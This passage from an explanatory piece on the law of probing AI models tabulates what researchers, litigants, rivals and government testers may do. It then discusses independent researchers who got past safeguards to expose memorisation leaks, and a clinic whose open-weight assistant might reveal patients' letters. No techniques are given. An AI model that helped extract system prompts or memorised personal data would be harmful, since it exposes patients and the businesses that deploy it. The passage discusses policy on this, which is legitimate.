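| An independent researcher with a hosted model | Ask ordinary research questions, but not bypass safeguards without permission | Where research ends and banned testing begins |
| A researcher with an open-weight model | Read and change the weights, within the licence and the law | What they may do with real people's data that comes out |
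| An author or publisher in court | Inspect what the judge orders or the parties agree | Whether the other side can object to evidence from queries that broke its terms |
| A rival after a system prompt | Very little under most companies' terms | Whether the prompt is a trade secret at all |
| A government tester | Use powers under the EU's AI Act, or rely on voluntary access in the US | How the tester handles personal data |

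Independent researchers are in the least secure position, though their work is often in the public interest. Much of the evidence about leaks from commercial models comes from people who got past safeguards, and some companies fixed faults after learning what these people had found. If only invited testers could do such work, developers would have more control over which faults became known.

The clinic has an advantage over most because it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so it can hire an auditor without asking an AI company for permission. It still has to protect the patients' letters and agree with its software supplier on what happens to the confidential prompt. A patient who suspects that the assistant has memorised her letter has fewer options. She can ask the clinic to search for it, but if she tries to extract it herself, the assistant's reply may contain someone else's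 letter.
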